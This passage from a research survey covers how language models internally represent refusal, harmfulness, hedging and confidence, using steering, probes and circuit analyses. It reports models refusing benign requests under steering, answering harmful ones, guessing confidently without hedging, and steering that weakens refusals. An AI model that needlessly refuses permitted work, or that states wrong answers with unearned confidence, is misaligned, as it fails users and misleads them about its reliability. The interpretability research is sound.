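A model can represent a request as harmful and still answer it, or represent it as harmless and still refuse. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) found evidence for this in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* by comparing two token positions: the last token of the user's instruction and the last token of the whole prompt, including the template tokens that follow the instruction.

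The researchers first compared harmful requests that the model refused with harmless ones that it answered. The activations for these two groups formed separate clusters at both the end of the instruction and the end of the prompt, which could reflect either the harm or the refusal. To find out which, the researchers added harmful requests that the model had answered and harmless ones that it had refused. At the end of the instruction, the activations for the answered harmful requests were closer to those for other harmful requests, but at the end of the prompt they were closer to those for other answered requests. Similarly, the activations for the refused harmless requests were closer to those for other harmless requests at the end of the instruction and to those for other refused requests at the end of the prompt.

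The clusters at the end of the prompt have another possible explanation. The model might have changed its assessment of the harm by then, and answered or refused accordingly. Zhao and colleagues tested this with a task in which "No" means that a request is harmless. They described what a user wanted, asked whether it could cause harm, and told the model to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. They then steered with a harmfulness direction from the end of the instruction or a refusal direction from the end of the prompt. Zhao and colleagues give these examples:

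| What the user wants | Answer without steering | Steering with harmfulness direction | Steering with refusal direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| To make a cake | No | Certainly | No |
| To make a bomb | Certainly | No (direction reversed) | No |

In the bomb example, the refusal direction changed the answer from "Certainly" to "No". "No" often begins a refusal, but here it meant that the request was safe. If the refusal direction had made the request seem more harmful, the answer should have stayed "Certainly". The refusal direction therefore seems to promote the language of refusal, while the harmfulness direction changes the assessment of harm. In Llama 2, the cosine similarity between the two directions was only about 0.1.

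Adding either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction to a harmless request can make a model refuse it, so a test that only counts refusals can't distinguish the two. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* describes a detector built from Qwen2's own harmfulness clusters. On harmful requests written to persuade the model to comply, it classified 75 percent correctly, compared with 17.8 percent for Llama Guard 3, a separate model trained to detect unsafe content. *HARC* (2026) uses a fine-tuning method that ties the two directions together, so that a model is less likely to represent a request as harmful without refusing it.

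### Eleven kinds of request

Models also decline requests for reasons unrelated to harm. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) covers 11 categories of request from four benchmarks. Six concern safety or content policy, including hate speech, crime and unqualified professional advice. Two cover requests beyond the model's abilities, which ask for something it doesn't support or treat it as a human being. Two more cover requests that are incomplete or have no definite answer. The last category comes from XSTest, the benchmark for needless refusals.

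The researchers computed a mean-difference direction for each category in three models with 7 to 9 billion weights. In Gemma-2-9B, the cosines between these directions were mostly 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were nearly at right angles. Directions recomputed from new samples of the same category had cosines of about 0.96 to 0.99, so sampling noise cannot explain the differences between categories. The safety directions were more similar to one another than to the directions for missing information or the model's limits.

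These cosines do not show how much the kinds of refusal share, because 10 of the 11 directions start from the same pool of benign requests. If the mean activations for benign requests, crime and incomplete requests were all equally far apart, they would form an equilateral triangle. The directions from the benign mean to the other two would then be 60 degrees apart, which gives a cosine of 0.5. Two kinds of refusal can therefore have a cosine near 0.5 even if they differ from each other as much as they differ from an ordinary answer.

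Steering gave clearer evidence of something shared. Joad and colleagues used a test set with 100 requests that call for refusal and 100 benign ones. The model without steering had refused exactly half of each group. An ideal direction would raise refusals in the first group to 100 percent and lower them in the second to zero. Instead, the directions raised both rates together, as these results for Gemma show:

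| Source of the direction | Refused when it should | Refused benign requests | Most common grounds for refusing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treating the model as human | 100% | 97% | The model's limits (100%) |
| Unsupported requests | 98% | 97% | The model's limits (100%) |
| Incomplete requests | 92% | 94% | Unclear request (76%) |
| Help with crime | 100% | 100% | Harm or ethics (88%) |
| Unqualified advice | 100% | 100% | Harm or ethics (100%) |
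| Needless refusals | 98% | 100% | Harm or ethics (60%) |

For example, Gemma handled $(100 + 3)/200$, or 51.5 percent, of the requests correctly when steered with the direction for treating the model as human, compared with 50 percent without steering.

The agreement in the table is partly a ceiling effect, because steering this strongly makes the model refuse nearly everything. Joad and colleagues therefore also varied the strength. The directions for requests outside safety took effect somewhat more gradually, but they followed the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing benign ones. The main exception was the direction for incomplete requests, which raised the two rates only to 65 and 70 percent in Llama and left them at 50 and 47 percent in Qwen.

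### Steering the tone of a refusal

The last column of the table shows differences in wording that refusal rates don't measure. Joad and colleagues steered a model with different directions as it answered a question about how to steal money from an old lady. With the direction for incomplete requests, it replied, "I can't understand what you're saying". With the one for unsupported requests, it said that it had no body. The direction for unqualified advice produced "I am not a lawyer", and one of the safety directions made the model say that anyone thinking of such a theft was "a bad person". All of these are refusals, but a user might take them as confusion, an apology for a technical limit, professional caution or an accusation.

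A language model identified the grounds in the table by classifying 25 steered replies for each direction. The link between direction and grounds was weaker in the other two models. Llama, when steered with the direction for treating the model as human, cited harm more often than its own limits.

A simple model can explain why the directions have similar effects on the decision and different effects on the wording. Suppose the activations contain one number for refusing, one for talk of harm and one for talk of the model's limits. A direction from crime requests might be (2, 2, 0), and one from unsupported requests (2, 0, 2). Their cosine is

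$$\frac{2 \times 2}{\sqrt{8} \times \sqrt{8}} = 0.5$$

Both raise the refusal number by 2, so they turn the same requests into refusals, but each brings its own vocabulary.

Joad and colleagues found a similar pattern with sparse autoencoders. In each category, they ranked features by how much more often they were active when the model refused than when it answered a benign request. A small set of features ranked highly across categories. A larger set ranked highly in only one or a few, including features for legal disclaimers and for replies such as "I don't understand". Steering with the average of a category's ten highest-ranked features produced much the same trade-off as before.

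The directions might affect tone only because they also change whether the model refuses. Khindkar and Povarova (2026), in *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, reduced this problem by using prompts that Gemma-2-9B already declined, such as requests for its system prompt. Its refusals usually concerned its nature as a language model. They added the direction for harmful requests and counted expressions such as "dangerous" and "illegal" per 100 tokens. The count rose from 2.55 to 3.95 at half the direction's natural strength, 7.11 at full strength and 10.37 at double strength. Random directions of the same size gave counts between 1.13 and 2.16.

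When asked to reveal its safety guidelines, the model normally introduced itself as Gemma. With steering at double strength, it responded that it would not assist in "any illegal or harmful activities". In a separate experiment, Khindkar and Povarova activated harm-related features during harmless questions. The model still answered most of them, but one refusal described learning a language as "a complex and potentially dangerous endeavor".

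The steering test used only ten prompts, and the list of expressions included "I cannot provide", which signals formal refusal as much as concern about harm. Some of the original replies were soft deflections, so the steering may have made them firmer as well as changing their subject. Steering the other way had a much weaker effect. Adding the direction for questions about the model itself to harmful requests raised the rate of phrases such as "as an AI" only from 0.21 to 2.75 per 100 tokens.

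A developer who wants politer refusals might therefore be able to change their wording without making the model more permissive. But the harmful-request direction affects both the wording and whether the model refuses. Adding a little of it changes the tone of an existing refusal, while adding a lot can make the model refuse a harmless question.

### Lack of knowledge and concern for safety

A model may decline to give a phone number because it has no information about the person or because the number is private. The two replies can look much alike. Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, compared these kinds of refusal using 213 sets of four closely matched prompts. Each set has one prompt that the model should refuse for lack of knowledge, one that it should refuse for safety, and an answerable version of each. An invented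 set might complete the question "How can I find the phone number for…" like this:

| Reason for refusing | Prompt to refuse | Matched prompt to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | the mayor of Atlantis? | the mayor's office in Boston? |
| Safety | a famous singer's home? | a famous singer's booking agent? |

The researchers studied Llama-3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-2-9B and a version of each with further training in both kinds of refusal. They kept a set of requests only if all six models refused the ones they were meant to refuse and answered the rest. This makes the comparison clean but leaves out borderline requests on which models are inconsistent.

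For each of the two kinds of refusal, Son and colleagues subtracted the activations for answerable prompts from those for refused ones. At the layer where the two directions were most alike, their cosine was between 0.699 and 0.794, depending on the model. This is better evidence of a shared component than the cosines between Joad's categories, because each kind of refusal has its own answerable prompts and the values are well above 0.5. But each value is the highest across layers, so it doesn't show how similar the directions typically are.

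Son and colleagues also split each direction into a common part, which lies halfway between the two, and a remainder at right angles to it. If both directions have length 1 and their cosine is $c$, the lengths of the parts are

$$\text{common} = \sqrt{\frac{1+c}{2}}, \qquad \text{remainder} = \sqrt{\frac{1-c}{2}}$$

This gives 0.92 to 0.95 for the common part and 0.32 to 0.39 for the remainder. Both figures follow directly from the cosine, so they are not further evidence. The common part would be large even for two directions at right angles, at 0.71.

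As a separate test, the researchers trained a probe to distinguish safety refusals from their answerable versions, then used it on the knowledge prompts. It was right 80 to 86 percent of the time, about as often as on the safety prompts. A probe trained on the knowledge prompts was right about 95 percent of the time on prompts of that kind, but only 58 to 63 percent of the time on the safety prompts, where guessing would be right 50 percent of the time.

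Son and colleagues interpret this to mean that safety refusals depend more on the shared component, while knowledge refusals depend more on a later stage. The knowledge probe may instead have relied on an easier clue. Many of the unanswerable prompts mention something fictional or nonexistent, so a probe could do very well on them by detecting unfamiliar names, without learning anything useful about safety. Recognising unfamiliar names is part of how a model comes to admit ignorance.

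The two kinds of refusal separated most clearly near the end of the network. The researchers took the part of the last layer's knowledge direction that is not shared with the safety direction, and measured how far each kind of refusal moved the activations along it. Both measurements stayed near zero through most of the layers, then moved in opposite directions in the last few. The direction common to both kinds of refusal promotes the words "sorry" and "regret" over "yes" and "sure". The difference between the knowledge and safety directions promotes "presently" on the knowledge side, and "illegal" and "privacy" on the safety side. In one example, steering with the knowledge-specific part made a refusal talk more about uncertainty, and steering with the safety-specific part made it talk more about safety.

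Based on these results, Son and colleagues propose a "commit-then-specify" account, in which a shared mechanism first commits the model to refusing and later layers supply the reason. This fits the teddy bear experiment, where a transplanted signal made the model refuse, and it then produced a reason to match.

The order in this account cannot apply to everything the model registers about a request. The model must detect that a mayor is fictional or a number is private before it can commit to refusing, and the difference in probe accuracy was already present in early layers. The late separation may mostly reflect how the model words its reasons for refusing, since the last layers prepare the next token. The measurement also favours late layers somewhat, because it does not correct for the length of the activation vectors, which usually grows through the network. However, Son and colleagues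 repeated the measurement with reference directions from earlier layers and again found the largest separation towards the end.

### How a simple control can work on a complex mechanism

Steering starts partway through the network, so it can bypass the computation that normally leads to a refusal. In *What Drives Representation Steering?*, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) traced what happens after that point. They compared three vectors for steering refusal. One was a mean difference, and the other two were trained by gradient descent with different objectives. The cosine similarities between the vectors were only 0.10 to 0.42.

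To find the connections that carry each vector's effect, the researchers compared runs with and without steering. They measured how well a circuit $C$ reproduces the effect in the whole model $M$ as

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

Here $m$ is the difference in score between the token the steered model outputs and the one it would have output without steering, and $\varnothing$ means that no connection carries the effect. For the mean difference, about 10 percent of the connections were enough to reach 0.85 in each of three models. In the two models where all three vectors were compared, the circuits overlapped by roughly 90 percent or more, and a circuit found for one vector also worked for the others. Random circuits of twice the size scored below 0.1.

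Vectors that look quite different can act through the same parts of a network, so low cosine similarity between them is poor evidence of separate mechanisms. A vector has thousands of numbers, and later layers may respond to only some of them. Cheng and colleagues could set 85 to 96 percent of the numbers, carefully chosen, to zero and keep most of the effect.

They also found that steering hardly depends on changes in which tokens the attention heads attend to. Holding the attention patterns at their unsteered values reduced performance by about 9 percent on average, while holding fixed the information that the heads pass on reduced it by 64 percent. In an ordinary refusal, attention has to connect words such as "bleach" and "ammonia" before the model can detect the danger. A steering vector supplies something like the result of that step, so the attention patterns don't need to change.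 This also means that the circuits, which include only connections from the steering layer onwards, reveal little about how a model recognises a reason to refuse.

The position where most of these studies measure refusal may also make control easier. Reblitz-Richardson estimated how many directions the activations effectively use there, at the last template tokens before the reply. The usual measure is the participation ratio, where $\lambda_i$ is the variance along the $i$-th principal direction:

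$$\text{PR} = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

If the variance is spread evenly over ten directions, the ratio is 10. At this position, the ratio was between 8.6 and 14.7 in four models. At positions inside the request, it was above 33 in the three models for which the study reports a comparison. Many different considerations may therefore affect the reply through a small number of directions. Unrelated directions also look more alike when the variance is concentrated in this way. In OLMo-3, a cosine at this position would have to exceed about 0.41 to stand out from chance, which is another reason for caution about moderate similarities.

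Several apparent conflicts between the studies come from differences in what they measured. Arditi and colleagues showed that one direction is enough to control refusal, and Wollschläger and colleagues showed that others can do it too, so only the stronger claim that refusal has a single direction is wrong. Zhao and colleagues found refusal directions to be fairly consistent across categories, while Joad and colleagues found them distinct. But Zhao's categories were all kinds of harm, and in Joad's data the safety directions also resemble one another most.

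Researchers disagree about whether different kinds of refusal converge inside the network. Son and colleagues argue for a shared commitment to refuse. Khindkar and Povarova favour two separate circuits, one for harmful requests and one for questions about the model itself. When they disabled harm-related features in a middle layer, refusals of harmful requests fell from 100 to 55 percent, while refusals of questions about the model stayed at 100 percent. When they disabled the features related to questions about the model, refusals of those questions fell to 35 percent, while refusals of harmful requests fell only to 95 percent.

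This selectivity could also arise if two separate detectors fed one refusal mechanism and the researchers had disabled the detectors. Khindkar and Povarova rejected this possibility because the two sets of features had their effects at different depths, but two detectors could also act at different depths. In a late layer, disabling the harm features weakened both kinds of refusal, as expected if they share a final stage. The experiment used only 10 to 20 prompts of each kind, too few to tell which account is right. Comparing circuits, as Cheng and colleagues did, would be a more direct test, but all three of their vectors came from safety refusals.

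## Hedging and admitting ignorance

A model can fairly easily recognise that nobody can give a phone number for the mayor of Atlantis, but it has more difficulty detecting that its recollection of a real bridge's opening year is unreliable. When it replies "I think it was 1932", it matters whether the weights supply the right year, whether the activations register how reliable that year is, and whether the wording reflects that reliability. Any of the three can fail without the others. For example, a model can hedge despite having the right year, or state a wrong year without hedging even though its activations register the doubt.

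### Hedges that express no doubt

People hedge for reasons other than doubt. Someone who calls a penguin "sort of a bird" may be an expert on penguins and is commenting on how well they fit the category. The linguist George Lakoff argued in 1973 that everyday categories have vague boundaries and that hedges can make a statement more or less fuzzy (Terranova, Birch and Ross, 2026, *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*). Hedges can also be polite. Passengers who have just checked their tickets often say "I think you may be in my seat." Japanese speakers use softening expressions to avoid sounding too assertive, while speakers of German, Mandarin and Hindi tend to use more words that strengthen a claim.

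A model that predicts human text learns all these uses of hedging. Even when a hedge in the text expresses doubt, the doubt is the writer's. People who write about the opening hours of a village museum mostly know them, so they write "The museum is closed on Mondays" without a "perhaps". A model that has learned how such sentences go, but not this museum's hours, gets the lowest loss by leaving out "perhaps" too. Its uncertainty appears when it predicts the day, because it spreads the probability over several days of the week. The software then samples one day, and the reader sees a statement with no hedge.

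### How often wrong answers carry a warning

In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) measured how five open models hedge without being asked to. They gave each model 142 factual questions twice, once in full and once without the key name, so that a question about Geronimo's tribe became "Of which tribe was this chief?" With the name missing, the models asked for clarification or declined on 34 percent of the questions. They gave answers in the other 471 cases, but only 27 of those answers mentioned the missing information or stated an assumption about it. The error rate rose from 39 percent on the full questions to 52 percent on the incomplete ones.

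Across both versions, 75.3 percent of the wrong answers carried no hedge. To find out how well the wording separated right from wrong answers, Sadi and colleagues used a measure called AUROC. Imagine picking one wrong answer and one right answer at random and guessing that the less certain-sounding one is wrong:

$$\text{AUROC} = P(\text{the wrong answer sounds less sure}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,P(\text{they sound equally sure})$$

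A score of 1 means that the wording always gives the error away, and 0.5 is no better than tossing a coin. The models hedged 24.7 percent of their wrong answers and 11.1 percent of their right ones. If we only distinguish hedged from unhedged answers, the calculation is

$$0.247 \times 0.889 + \tfrac{1}{2}\,(0.247 \times 0.111 + 0.753 \times 0.889) \approx 0.57$$

Sadi and colleagues got a score of 0.56 with a three-level scale, which also separates out words like "definitely". The score is low mainly because the models rarely hedge. In about 70 percent of the pairs, both answers are hedged or neither is, so the wording doesn't distinguish them. Hedged answers were still wrong more often than unhedged ones, 64 percent of the time compared with 40 percent.

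The figure of 75.3 percent slightly overstates how often the models answered without any qualifier, because the raters put mild qualifiers such as "likely" in the same category as plain statements. The researchers had also told the models to answer concisely, which may have discouraged hedging. The share of wrong answers that were unhedged ranged from 61 percent for Gemma 4 31B to 83 percent for Nemotron 3 Super. These measurements cover only wording, so they don't show whether the models had registered any doubt.

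### A default that familiar names switch off

Lindsey and colleagues found part of a mechanism for registering ignorance in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They tested the model with an unfamiliar name, Michael Batkin. When the prompt was only the start of a sentence about the sport Batkin plays, with no user or assistant in it, the model completed it with "Pickleball". When a user asked the same thing in a conversation, the model generated an apology and a statement that it could find no definite record of such a person.

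In the graph for that apology, features related to sport push the model to name a sport, but a group of "can't answer" features outweighs them. These features are typically active when the assistant lacks information or questions something the user has assumed. Features for the conversation format activate them directly, so they seem to be active by default when a user asks something. The tokens of a name and a general feature for first names also activate "unfamiliar name" features, which strengthen the "can't answer" features.

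The model therefore has to switch the default off to answer a question. When the user asks about the basketball player Michael Jordan instead, features for Jordan activate "known entity" and "known answer" features. These inhibit the "unfamiliar name" and "can't answer" features, and the model replies "Basketball".

The same features help explain a mistake. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper he did not write. When asked for one by Josh Batson, a less famous researcher who worked on the study, it responded that it could not confidently name one. Several of the "known" features from the Jordan prompt were active for Karpathy, though more weakly, and none of the "known answer" features were active for Batson.

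A small invented circuit shows how weak recognition can be enough to remove the doubt. Let $k$ be the activation of the "known" features, $n$ that of the "unfamiliar name" features and $c$ that of the "can't answer" features:

$$n = \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - 2k), \qquad c = \mathrm{ReLU}(2 + n - 4k)$$

The 2 in the second formula is the constant push from the conversation format. The numbers below are invented, but the replies are real.

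| Request | $k$ | $n$ | $c$ | Reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael Batkin's sport | 0 | 1 | 3 | Admits ignorance |
| Michael Jordan's sport | 1 | 0 | 0 | Right answer |
| A paper by Josh Batson | 0 | 1 | 3 | Admits ignorance |
| A paper by Andrej Karpathy | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | Wrong answer |

On this account, the circuit responds to how familiar the name is, which is only a rough guide to whether the model has the particular fact. A model whose training data often mentions Karpathy will usually have more facts about him than about Batson, but it may not have the title of one of his papers.

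Most of the interventions supported the account. When Lindsey and colleagues activated the "known answer" features in the Batkin prompt, the model named a seemingly random sport, in one case chess. When they suppressed these features in the Jordan prompt, it sometimes replied with words such as "Underspecified". When they suppressed the "known" features strongly enough in the Karpathy prompt, the model declined to answer.

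One intervention, activating the "unfamiliar name" features in the Jordan prompt, did not make the model decline. The invented circuit behaves the same way. With $k$ at 1, raising $n$ to 1 gives $2 + 1 - 4 = -1$, so $c$ stays at zero. To have any effect, $n$ would have to exceed 2, twice the highest value it reaches naturally. The failure is therefore compatible with the proposed circuit, but it may also mean that the circuit is missing something. Lindsey and colleagues generally had to push features far beyond their original activations to get interesting effects, and they conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism.

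### Features for known and unknown names

Their work followed *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024), in which Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues asked Gemma 2 models, which are smaller and open, for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They scored each sparse autoencoder feature by subtracting how often it was active on unknown names from how often it was active on known ones. They then chose the feature with the highest minimum score across the four subjects, so that a feature that worked well only for basketball players would not be selected. They chose a feature for unknown names in the same way, with the subtraction reversed. This second feature was active on "Michael Joordan" and on the invented film "20 Angry Men".

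Steering with the "unknown" feature made the chat version of Gemma 2 2B decline nearly all of 100 questions about unknown names, including many it would otherwise have answered. Removing the feature's direction from the model's weights greatly reduced such refusals. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. As with Claude, the steering had to be strong: the researchers added a vector about twice as long as the typical residual stream vector at that layer.

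The autoencoders were trained on the base model, so these features existed before the chat model learned to decline such questions. Fine-tuning could then have connected the features to replies such as "I don't have information about that", much as it may connect knowledge of harm to refusal.

Ferrando and colleagues also found that steering affects recall. Certain attention heads carry facts from a name to the end of the prompt, and they attend more to known names than to unknown ones. Adding the "unknown" feature at a known name weakened this attention. Steering therefore changes both the model's access to the fact and its assessment of that access, and the model may decline partly because it can no longer retrieve the fact. When the researchers asked Gemma 2 2B whether it was sure it knew a name, it was more likely to answer "Yes" even for unknown names, and steering changed this only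 slightly.

### Doubt that does not decide the reply

The activations of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct contain information about whether a question can be answered, though this seems to have little to do with whether the model declines to answer. In a test with 3,369 questions, a linear probe at layer 15 separated answerable from unanswerable ones with 97.4 percent accuracy, averaged over the two groups. But the model declined only 24.4 percent of the unanswerable questions, compared with 27 percent of the answerable ones. A probe trained to predict correct refusals reached at most 74.1 percent. On average, the unanswerable questions that the model answered lay slightly further towards the "unanswerable" side of the activations than those it declined.

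The real gap may be smaller than the measured one. The answerable questions came from trivia collections, while the unanswerable ones included matters of opinion, hypotheticals and predictions, so a probe could do very well by recognising the style of a trivia question. The test also counted a thoughtful reply to a question of opinion as a failure to decline. Because it involved no steering, it cannot show whether the model uses the information the probe found.

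Models use their confidence to decide whether to answer when they have an explicit option to decline. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o 1,000 multiple-choice questions and measured its confidence as the probability of the option it chose. They then asked the same questions with a fifth option for not answering and a prompt that advised caution. The model declined 56.6 percent of them. When its earlier confidence was 10 percentage points higher, it was about 12 points less likely to decline. Confidence predicted declining much better than the question's difficulty or subject did.

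Even so, GPT-4o relied only loosely on its confidence when choosing which questions to answer. Declining more than half of them raised its accuracy only from 63.7 to 69.1 percent. On a separate set of questions, its confidence had separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.90. If that held here too, answering only the 43 percent of questions on which it was most confident would have raised its accuracy above 80 percent.

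Kumaran and colleagues also steered Gemma 3 27B with a confidence vector, and the share of questions it declined ranged from 66.5 percent at one extreme of steering to 7.0 percent at the other. This is weaker evidence about confidence than it seems, because they built the vector by comparing trials where the best answer was far more probable than declining with trials where it was only slightly more probable. The vector could therefore contain a direct push towards or away from declining, along with any general sense of confidence. Their first experiment avoids this problem because they measured confidence before the model had the option to decline.

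*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) examines when a model's confidence forms. The researchers had Gemma 3 27B answer trivia questions and then rate its confidence. The rating depended on activations at the line break straight after the answer, which cannot contain information from the later request for a rating. When the researchers copied this activation from a question with a low rating to one with a high rating, the rating for the second question fell, although the question and answer were unchanged. Steering just before the answer had no effect. Activations at the line break accounted for 38 percent of the variation in the ratings, while the probabilities of the answer's tokens accounted for 10 percent.

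This timing could be a problem for hedging, because "I think" normally comes before the answer, too early to reflect an assessment that forms afterward. The model could still add "but check the year" or, as discussed under self-correction, retract the answer. Some information is available earlier, however. Ferrando and colleagues found a feature in a small Gemma chat model that was active before the answer and separated wrong from right answers with an AUROC of 0.73. On ordinary web text, the same feature responds to phrases about undisclosed or unknown facts. Sadi and colleagues used different models and questions, but the gap between 0.73 for a single feature and 0.56 for wording suggests that models represent more uncertainty than their wording conveys.

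### A direction for sounding unsure

The expression of doubt has its own direction in a model's activations. Ji, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations*, had another language model score how uncertain each reply sounded. They then found a direction by subtracting the average activations for questions that got confident-sounding answers from the average for questions that got doubtful-sounding ones. Adding this direction made the replies of three small chat models sound less certain, and subtracting it made them sound more certain. A direction found with one set of questions also worked on two other sets.

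To compare this with the model's own uncertainty, Ji and colleagues sampled several answers to each question, grouped those with the same meaning and calculated the semantic entropy:

$$H = -\sum_{c} p_c \log p_c$$

Here $p_c$ is the share of answers in group $c$. If a model names Bournemouth every time someone asks for England's 29th largest city, the entropy is 0, whether or not it adds "maybe". If half its answers name one city, 30 percent name another and 20 percent name a third, the entropy is about 1.03.

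In Llama 3.1 8B, the correlation between how uncertain the model sounded and its semantic entropy was 0.59 on one set of questions, 0.38 on another and only 0.05 on a third. The third correlation is low partly because a model that answers "I don't know" every time has an entropy of zero, and Llama declined 43 percent of the questions in that set. But Llama also gave many wrong answers with high entropy and confident wording, which are the ones most likely to mislead a user.

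Ji and colleagues tried to correct such answers by adding the direction in proportion to the gap between the two kinds of uncertainty. Averaged over the three sets, confident wrong answers from Llama fell from 32.4 to 22.3 percent of replies, but correct answers also fell, from 48.5 to 46.4 percent, and refusals rose from 19.1 to 27.9 percent. On the first set, the uncertainty direction lowered confident errors from 23.3 to 19.0 percent, but random vectors achieved most of that improvement, lowering them to 20.1 percent. On the other two sets, the direction did clearly better than random vectors.

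Ji and colleagues describe a single direction as governing verbal uncertainty. As with refusal, their experiments show that one direction is enough to control the behaviour, but others may work too. The direction may also combine hedging with refusing, because the models rarely hedged without refusing in their ordinary output.

Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi (2026), in *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence*, studied how a model words doubt when memory plays no part. They gave Qwen3-4B short stories, such as one about a pencil in a red, white or blue box. If the story rules out only the white box, the pencil "might" be in the blue one, but if it also rules out the red box, the pencil "is" in the blue one. The model could express doubt in three ways, depending on the prompt. For the cases where the model had been too certain, the researchers then took 20 features they had linked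 to uncertainty and amplified them to about three times their normal activation.

| Way of expressing doubt | Too certain when the story left doubt | Errors corrected by amplifying the features |
|---|---|---|
| Words such as "might" | 14% | 32 of 34 |
| "I don't know" | 27% | 30 of 82 |
| A score from 1 to 5 | 80% | 1 of 241 |

The same features affected both "might" and "I don't know", so they don't just promote one word. The features had almost no effect on the scores, because the model gave the top score an average probability of 0.95 when it was wrong.

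Suppressing the 20 uncertainty features reduced correct expressions of uncertainty from 99 percent to zero, while suppressing the 20 most important features for certainty changed nothing. Mazzaccara and colleagues conclude that certainty is this model's default, supported by many shared features, and that a small group of features has to override it before the model expresses doubt.

Claude's default in the Batkin case is the opposite, since it declines unless something familiar suppresses the "can't answer" features. But the two models faced different decisions. Claude had to choose whether to begin an answer, after training that discouraged made-up facts about unfamiliar people. Qwen had to continue a sentence that the researchers had begun with "The stamp" or a similar subject, and most such sentences in ordinary text continue with a plain "is". Claude also guessed "Pickleball" when it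 only had to continue a sentence. A model could therefore decline by default but sound certain once it begins to answer.

### Choosing a word for a probability

A model with an accurate estimate still has to put it into words. In *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026) gave nine models sets of simulated predictions for events such as floods and asked them to choose one of seven phrases, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain". The models usually chose the same phrase when given the same numbers again, but they often chose a stronger phrase for a lower probability than for a higher one. They did worse when they had to describe how uncertain a prediction was.

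In another version, the prompt gave the most likely probability directly, so the models did not have to work it out. This did not solve the problem, which suggests that the difficulty lies in choosing the words. However, most of the models were small, and the score penalised a model for leaving some of the phrases unused. The result probably applies less to the largest current models, although GPT-5.4 was one of the nine tested.

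### What training rewards

A model's hedges will track its own confidence only if its training is based on its own mistakes. Developers can ask the model many questions, find those it usually gets wrong and train it to reply "I'm not sure" to them. Which questions these are depends on what the model has learned, so its features for known names and for doubt help it predict the right reply. Learning to copy another writer's "I'm not sure" doesn't encourage the model to use these features, because that writer's gaps in knowledge are different. Ferrando and colleagues note that Gemma 2's developers included training data that encouraged refusals in order to reduce false claims.

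Tests often reward the opposite behaviour. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, compare models to students who guess on a hard exam. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn nothing. A guess with probability $p$ of being right then earns $p$ points on average, so guessing is better than admitting ignorance even when $p$ is 0.01. If a wrong answer costs $c$ points, a guess earns on average

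$$p - c\,(1 - p)$$

which is above zero only if $p > c/(1+c)$. With a penalty of 3 points, the model should answer only if it is more than 75 percent likely to be right. Kalai and colleagues want developers to change the scoring of the main existing benchmarks, because a few extra tests for false claims would not outweigh the many that reward guessing. They published a later version of the argument in Nature, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026).

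Human ratings can also discourage hedging. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, and reward models learn this preference. It adds that even WildBench, a benchmark that gives partial credit for expressing uncertainty, appears to score "I don't know" below a fair answer with small factual errors.

The behaviour that Sadi and colleagues measured fits this explanation but does not prove it. Pretraining alone would also produce fluent guesses, as it did with "Pickleball". To separate the two causes, developers would have to train models that differ only in their scoring rules and compare how they hedge.

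Post-training can improve the calibration of the confidence that models express. A model is well calibrated if, for example, 70 percent of the answers it gives with 70 percent confidence are right. Terranova and colleagues compared base models with their instruction-tuned versions in seven languages. They found that instruction tuning improved the calibration of confidence expressed in words or numbers but worsened that of token probabilities. Token probabilities were still the best calibrated on multiple-choice questions, followed in order by agreement between repeated answers, hedging words and stated numbers.

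A reward can also apply to the strength of a hedge. Suppose readers take a certain phrase to mean a probability of $q$, and $y$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. If the reward is $1 - (y - q)^2$ and the model's chance of being right is $p$, the average reward is

$$1 - p\,(1-q)^2 - (1-p)\,q^2$$

If $p$ is the model's real chance of being right and $q$ is the chance its phrasing conveys, the slope of the expected reward with respect to $q$ is $2(p - q)$. The expected reward is therefore highest when $q$ equals $p$, and it falls if the model sounds too sure or too doubtful.

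This requires a value of $q$ for every phrase, and readers disagree about the values. When Terranova and colleagues asked English speakers what range of confidence a hedged answer conveyed, the average range was 23 percentage points wide. Italian and Hindi speakers read more confidence into the weakest phrases than most others, and Japanese speakers read less into the strongest ones. A reward that fixed "probably" at 0.7 in every language would train a model to sound well calibrated to some readers and overconfident or too cautious to others.

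## Self-correction

A model corrects itself when it replaces something wrong in its reasoning or answer with something right, without anyone pointing out the mistake. Unlike an opening "I think", a correction can reflect doubts that form only after the model has answered.

Researchers often measure things that are easier to count, such as how often a model writes "wait" or changes its answer. These invented replies to "What is 17 times 6?" show how the measures can disagree:

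| Reply | Words of correction | Answer changes | Answer improves |
|---|---|---|---|
| "102. Wait, let me check. 60 plus 42 is 102." | Yes | No | No |
| "112. That is 60 plus 42, so 102." | No | Yes | Yes |
| "102. Wait, I forgot to carry the one, so 112." | Yes | Yes | No |
| "112. Wait, 60 plus 42 is 102." | Yes | Yes | Yes |

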